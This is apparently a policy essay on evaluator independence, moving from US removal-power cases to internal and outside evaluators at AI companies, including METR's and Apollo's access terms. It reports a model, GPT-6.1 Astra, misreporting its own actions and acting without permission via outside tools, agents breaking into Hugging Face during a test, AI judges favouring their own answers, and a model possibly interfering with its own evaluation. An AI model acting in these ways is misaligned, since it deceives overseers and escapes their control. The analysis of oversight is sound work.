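Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* rests on accountability to voters. People can vote out a president who governs badly, but not a commissioner. If the president can't dismiss the commissioner either, voters don't know whom to blame for a bad decision, and the president can truthfully say that somebody else made it.

Officials protected from the president can also still face political pressure. Roberts argues that officials who no longer fear the president tend to become more responsive to Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon them to hearings. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the decision, gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman with close links to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and he seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty.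 The law then protected him from a president whom voters had elected to do something different.

The principle also has no obvious limit. Roberts wrote that if Congress may protect any official from dismissal whenever that seems reasonable, it could remove most of the government from the president's control, including the departments of commerce and education.

Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the government against the dismissed inspectors general in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025). He argued that dismissal at will is the Constitution's overwhelming default and that the narrow exceptions did not cover the inspectors general.

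An evaluator can also do harm. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative law judge sided with the company after a full trial. The commission eventually dropped the case, but first vacated the judge's ruling so that other companies couldn't use it. The foundation blames officials who were beyond the president's control. But the judge was also protected from dismissal, and might have been less willing to rule against the commission otherwise.

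Sotomayor replied that presidents had always had some control over commissioners. The president could dismiss one who neglected the job, usually chose the chair, and had influence over the budget. She also argued that accountability competes with other values, such as stability and impartiality, and quoted Daniel Webster's warning that officials who fear removal become servile.

Roberts's argument is strongest for officials who make rules, bring prosecutions or impose fines, because they govern people who never voted for them. It is weaker for an evaluator who only reports, because a president who disagrees with an inspector general's finding can ignore it, so control over policy stays with the elected leader. Voters also can't hold a president responsible for a failure they never hear about. An investigation can still damage innocent people and take up much of officials' time, so there has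 to be some way to remove a bad inspector general. Allowing dismissal only for cause would provide one, though that restriction might not survive in court after *Slaughter*.

The court hinted at such a distinction when it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress in its own work. It added that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its functions, as long as it does not impose them on the president. This reasoning supports evaluators who work for Congress, such as GAO, but would not clearly protect inspectors general, who work inside the president's departments. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term, but GAO cannot order a department to do anything.

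### Protections that survive

If a president can dismiss an evaluator at any time, only rules that also bind the successor still offer protection, such as a duty to publish a report on a fixed date. The successor may write a milder report, but readers can compare it with last year's. The duty works best when the law prescribes the report's contents, such as a list of every weapon tested and whether it worked. Otherwise, the successor can leave out an embarrassing programme and few readers will notice.

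Secrecy can also limit what evaluators publish. Since its report for 2021, the Pentagon's testing office has included some findings only in a restricted version for Congress and officials. Some of the withheld details could help an enemy, but outside experts can no longer check whether all of them would.

Reporting to a second body gives the evaluator a reader the department's head does not control. This is most useful when the report goes to both at once, as the testing director's does, because the head then cannot delay it. But its value depends on the second body's willingness to act. The two senators who asked for the reasons behind the January dismissals did not get them, and Congress did not force the president to answer. When the president's party controls both houses, few members may want to act on a report.

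A rule that makes a decision wait for a report is harder to evade. If the testing director's post is empty, somebody still has to sign the report before a weapon can enter full production, so the department has a reason to keep the office working. The president could appoint someone who will sign any report, but the Senate can refuse to confirm that person, though a president may be able to use an acting official for months.

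The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedures, and suggests that Congress could use them more. For example, Congress could require a multi-member agency to have a quorum, or a larger majority for important decisions. A president who dismissed all the opposing members might then leave the agency unable to act. This could backfire for an agency that evaluates others, because a president who wants weaker enforcement could stop a safety regulator from acting just by dismissing enough members to deny it a quorum.

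Evaluators outside the executive provide protection if all these rules fail, because they can repeat the work. GAO already publishes yearly assessments of major weapons programmes, though it does not run its own combat tests and relies on the Pentagon for much of its data. A president who wants to suppress a finding has to both dismiss the inspector general and keep GAO away from the records. In the earlier model, this raises *p*, the chance that someone exposes a softened report, even when the evaluator has no protection from dismissal.

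## Staff who assess their own company's AI models

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ teams of evaluators to test each model before its release. Like inspectors general, these evaluators work for the organisation they assess. But a company can abolish its testing team at any time, whereas inspectors general hold offices that Congress created.

### From test results to a release

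Some tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure alignment, meaning how well the model does what people want. An evaluator might give the model a long task and check whether it truthfully reports what it did. Evaluators also try to get around the model's safeguards, as a criminal would.

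The team tests early versions while training continues, then the finished model. It compares the results with the limits in the company's safety framework, a published document that sets out what the company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Senior staff review the results and advise the executives, who can release the model, delay it for more work or drop it.

Evaluators have to make many judgements during an assessment. A model that fails a hacking test after an hour may pass after a week with better tools, so they have to decide when to stop trying. They also have to decide whether a strange result is a warning sign or a fault in the test.

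An unfavorable finding about a model can waste months of colleagues' work and embarrass whoever chose the training method. It can also delay the launch, which can cost the company sales if a rival launches first. The executives who have to explain the delay to investors also decide the evaluators' pay, promotion and budget.

Evaluators may also own shares in the company. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million worth, and shelving a flawed model would cut their value by 3%, or $60,000. Releasing the model carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cut their value by 20%, an average loss of $40,000. The evaluator has some financial reason to worry about accidents, but would still be $20,000 better off on average if a softened finding led to the model's release. The calculation leaves out any harm to the public that the company doesn't pay for.

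During training, the people who build a model often test it themselves, which creates a self-review threat. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that they have strong incentives to release models quickly and may play down worrying results, consciously or not. He notes that a separate team sometimes runs the final tests with prompts the builders have not seen. This stops the builders from tuning the model to the test prompts, but both teams still answer to the same executives.

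### Who hears the finding

OpenAI's safety framework, revised in April 2025, assigns the review to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can reject its advice, though the board can reverse their decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model, then had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead. In both arrangements, staff report bad results to executives who control their careers before the board hears about them.

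Board members mostly work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. Schuett therefore proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, as most listed companies have. The staff who build a product would still manage its risks, and specialists would still challenge them. The auditors would tell the board how far to trust what both groups report.

The auditors would not have to repeat every test. Schuett suggests that they attend staff discussions of results, question convenient interpretations, and check whether the company keeps its promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. They could also hear from an engineer whose manager has threatened to fire anyone who objects to a release.

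*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how staff could audit their own company. Audits of a model go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Audits of who can approve a release or override an objection stay valid for longer and cost less. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could launch three between annual audits.

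One proposal is for an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. In-house auditors can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but people have more reason to doubt their independence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already requires companies to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets each company choose who does the checking.

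Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. An audit could delay a release by weeks or months. A board may also be unable to act on what it hears. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what an audit team would have changed.

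### The model that OpenAI shelved

Internal evaluators can sometimes stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1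 Astra gave up less often but fell short of the company's standard for safety and alignment.

This is fairly strong evidence that a bad finding can outweigh a commercial plan, because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers. However, dropping the model was easier than it would have been a year earlier. In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another accident would have been very damaging, and Altman had just endorsed a call to slow down. OpenAI also had another release for the conference, GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model that cost a fifth as much as Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

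OpenAI's executives seem to have been less receptive before the attack on Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees warned them that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites the New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI later replayed the attack with new monitoring systems, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees had identified a serious gap.

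Jain's team had test results for a particular model and a standard to compare them with. In the earlier episode, staff warned about the quality of the testing itself. A company may have no agreed standard for that, and fixing the problems would have delayed every model.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Some capabilities are hard to test directly, so a company may ask its staff for their opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In one section, the company concluded that these models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The evidence on what Opus 4.6 could do came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

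METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section with access to some unpublished material. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so create danger, well before it fully automated that research.

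The sample was small even for measuring opinion within the company. If one employee in six disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A larger sample would not fix errors that most employees share. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Anthropic's staff also had an interest in the answer. A finding that the model could replace researchers might have required the company to adopt costlier safeguards. Many of the people who know a model best have also spent months building or using it. METR did not accuse anyone of answering dishonestly.

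METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A company's evaluators can reach the right answer by a method that would not have revealed a mistake. The public learned about the weak method here because Anthropic had let an outsider see the details.

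### AI models that grade AI models

A company may test a model on more conversations than its staff could read, so it uses AI models, often its own, to grade them. Using its own models is a form of self-review. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, so a model with harmful goals could have interfered with its own evaluation.

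In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues studied whether AI judges favour their own answers by comparing them with human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that this was bias.

A possible explanation came in 2024, when Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those by people or other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew. A model used as a judge can therefore favour its own work even when the author isn't identified.

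Choosing a different judge from the same company may not be enough to prevent bias. In 2025 Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models higher than the quality of the answers warranted.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was often justified. But when a stronger model got an answer wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer that answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding made this less common.

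Companies have since replaced all these models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The studies also mostly measure answer quality, whereas a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model did something dangerous. In safety evaluation, a small error can change whether a model passes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 10,000 test conversations, or 2%, and the company's limit is 1.5%. A judge that misses 30% of those cases will count only 140, or 1.4%, and the model will pass.

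People could check the judge by rereading a random sample of the conversations it cleared. In this example, 60 of the 9,860 cleared conversations contain misbehaviour, so a sample of 500 would include about three, while a sample of 50 would probably include none. A judge from another company would also help, unless both models learned to miss the same things from similar training data. Evaluators also need records of what the model did, not just its own account, because without them they could easily miss GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions.

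### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators, who came from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research.

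The Wall Street Journal later reconstructed what happened in an investigation that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, a news site published a story about the secret design of OpenAI's latest model, and the company began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, of passing on information. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

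Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not given details or put anything in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

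Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three fired OpenAI safety researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denied leaking any. In an open letter, they said they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

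OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. The company told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and told the Journal that their use of Signal was not the only reason it fired them.

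Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. An AI company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Signal was not an approved channel. Disappearing messages also make innocence harder to prove. But the three had pressed OpenAI on safety, and Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. The Navy's appeal court faced the same difficulty with the Marine judge who suspected retaliation.

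The dismissals can discourage other evaluators even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who know that two colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR, but not what the exact offence was, may decide to say less to METR because they can't tell what to avoid. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors, which would protect a company's secrets as well as its employees.

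On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to the blogger thezvi, the three objected that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to.

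### Legal protection for employees who speak up

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives some protection to employees who report dangers. The table is based on LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | The same, and a serious danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law |
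| Whom they may tell about it | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | For a catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similarly responsible colleague with authority to investigate |

Internal evaluators probably belong in the last column, although the law does not say exactly which jobs count. They can report a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own safety framework. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and executives cannot lawfully keep the reports from the board. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any officer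 or director accused in the report.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to it. The employer must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule would have helped the Marine judge, because an unclear record counts against the employer.

The definition of a catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. An evaluator who finds that a model often deceives users may have a good reason to delay its release but no catastrophic risk to report. LawAI's analysts worry that employees will keep quiet because they can't be sure a danger is large enough to qualify.

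California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53 counts a developer as large, takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The threat of a lawsuit is more serious, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating. But a company may be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, since only a few people may know about the problem.

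SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test their models. An earlier version of the bill did, but legislators removed that protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press.

SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. If OpenAI did dismiss Balesni and Korbak for talking to METR, the law might not have protected those conversations, whatever they were about. Balesni had also discussed his proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with a director and a senior executive. The law could cover those discussions, but only if he reasonably believed he was reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators if a developer punishes them for a report, for example by ending their access to its models.

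## Outside evaluators at AI companies

An AI company can dismiss an employee who assesses its models, while an evaluator from another organisation keeps their job after an unwelcome report but can lose access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires developers to give outside evaluators access, so evaluators need permission to test an unreleased model, read its training records or interview the developer's staff.

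That permission has usually been brief. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. But in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's.

### Two pledges and an accord

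Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in an essay that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes at length. Amodei wanted every frontier AI developer to host a team of outside evaluators who would verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and their training. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed. Sam Altman soon promised outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

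Later that month, executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes a promise of independent evaluation. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord did not specify how the evaluations should work, so each company still had to agree with its evaluators on what they could see and publish.

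### The dispute over editorial control

Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported (via The Indian Express) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

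The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but an engineer is less likely to criticise a manager while a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can work at only one developer also can't compare it with others, and has no other placement if that one ends.

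Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

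A company that can redact confidential information can still control much of what a report says if it also decides what counts as confidential. Suppose evaluators find that a model lied about its work in 12% of trials, and the developer classifies the figure as confidential. The evaluators can still write that the model "sometimes" lied, but that would also be true if it had lied in 0.1% of trials. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

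METR had accepted similar terms before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, desks in its offices, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that they did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged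 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as the three kinds of information above. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

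This right to object matters because readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. If METR writes that a redaction hides something important to its conclusions, readers will suspect Anthropic. The right is weaker when METR can't explain its objection without revealing the secret.

The terms protect what METR writes better than they protect its access to Anthropic. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff know the company could ask them to leave. He puts METR's workforce at about 35, so the six people at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of it. Losing access would disrupt much of METR's work, even though Anthropic does not pay METR's staff.

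### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. SecureBio is therefore in much the same position as a manager who rates a project while hoping for promotion, because Anthropic will read the review before deciding whether to grant these benefits. Anthropic may only want to see whether SecureBio handles secrets carefully, but SecureBio cannot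 know whether anything else will count.

Under SecureBio's own rules, it controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and developers may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. These rules do not help if Anthropic refuses permission to publish at all.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a different conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses, so Accenture could lose sales as well as its evaluation contract if it found Claude unsafe.

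| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others | Anthropic |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Material for a narrow review | Still under discussion in October, after a promise of employee-like access |
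| Who controls publication | METR, apart from narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | Still under discussion in October |

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it, and Anthropic did not reply. The conflict is hard to reconcile with the independence Anthropic expects of evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should not, for example, own Anthropic shares or take its funding.

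An accounting firm can put its auditors and consultants in separate departments, and Accenture could do the same with Faculty. But the same owners would still profit from both, which would weaken independence in appearance even if everyone on Faculty's team were honest.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can, depending on the task, see saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. The terms differ considerably between the four.

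| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with restrictions on staff interviews |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
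| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Goodfire's task looks more like consulting than evaluation. thezvi compares it to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but OpenAI can still offer it more than an ordinary client could, because it might one day buy the company.

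In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can therefore turn away an assessor who has been difficult without ending its relationship with the assessor's organisation.

### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

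The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If there is a gap in the test records, Apollo can report the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

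The rule gives OpenAI a chance to correct errors, which is fair because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But it also gives OpenAI a say over facts that leave no written record, such as pressure from a manager.

Employees whom OpenAI has not approved for interviews also cannot speak to Apollo in confidence. If one contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI introduced this rule within weeks of dismissing the three safety researchers, so an employee with a complaint about a superior might reasonably keep quiet.

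METR had suggested the opposite in October, when it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers think the agreements give assessors far less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Blogger thezvi adds that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

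Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and by his account nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, which are looser than Altman's promise.

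On the published terms, the critics are right about access. An OpenAI employee can read Slack, talk to colleagues without asking permission and stay longer than six weeks. OpenAI's better argument is that this is a first phase. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, on how test results affect decisions to release a model. It has also agreed in principle to a further METR assessment, but the two have not settled its scope. OpenAI can decide on both after seeing how the first round turns out, so the assessors have a reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

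### The evaluators' own standard

Outside evaluators have tried to agree on shared terms, partly so that a developer can't play one off against another. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and answer questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest.

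SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies each part:

- **Access and resources.** It asks to test models as close as possible to the version the public will use, and also without their safety filters, so that it can see what a criminal could do after getting around them. If the access was inadequate, it says so in its report.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It never takes money that depends on the result, and it discloses whether the developer paid anything.
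- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods.** It discloses which tests it ran, with which settings, and how long it had.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds trade secrets and anything that could help someone make a weapon, and says whether the gaps materially affect its conclusions.

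SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions secret from developers, to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the questions a developer might have seen.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows the main weakness of the AEF-1 standard. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortage of time, as the standard requires. Readers therefore know to put less weight on the result, but the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

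Embedded evaluators need further conditions because they depend on the developer for longer. In September evaluators issued a public letter asking for, as minimum terms, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition.

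Evaluators could enforce such terms by refusing to work without them. This is difficult while developers can choose another evaluator, and an evaluator may also believe that a limited assessment is better for the public than none. Transluce accepted OpenAI's limits on what it may publish, even though its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.

### METR's money

METR is an outside evaluator at both companies, so its independence matters more than that of any other outside evaluator. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI developers. It is funded by foundations, individuals and other donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

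AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units of text for which they normally charge customers. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. METR uses the tokens for research, and Gyges does not suggest that it sells them, but getting them free saves METR money it would otherwise have to raise.

METR disclosed in one report that free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Donors could pay for the products, and with $71 million METR could presumably buy many of the tokens it needs, but donors can't buy access to unreleased models. This access is probably the largest part of METR's gain *B* in the earlier model of softening.

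Gyges also questions where the donations come from. He traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but admits he can't prove it. Even if he is right, an investor two steps away has less influence over a report than a client who pays for it, particularly since METR has many other donors.

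### METR's friends

The stronger criticism concerns personal ties between evaluators and AI company staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic by that standard.

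The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan article that cites the New York Post, traces the ties to METR's origins. According to the article, METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, who had once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. METR has been a separate organisation since 2023, so this history is weaker evidence about its present staff than their own disclosures are.

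METR responds that it discloses these ties, keeps control of its research methods, and has recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Considering skills is realistic, because only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

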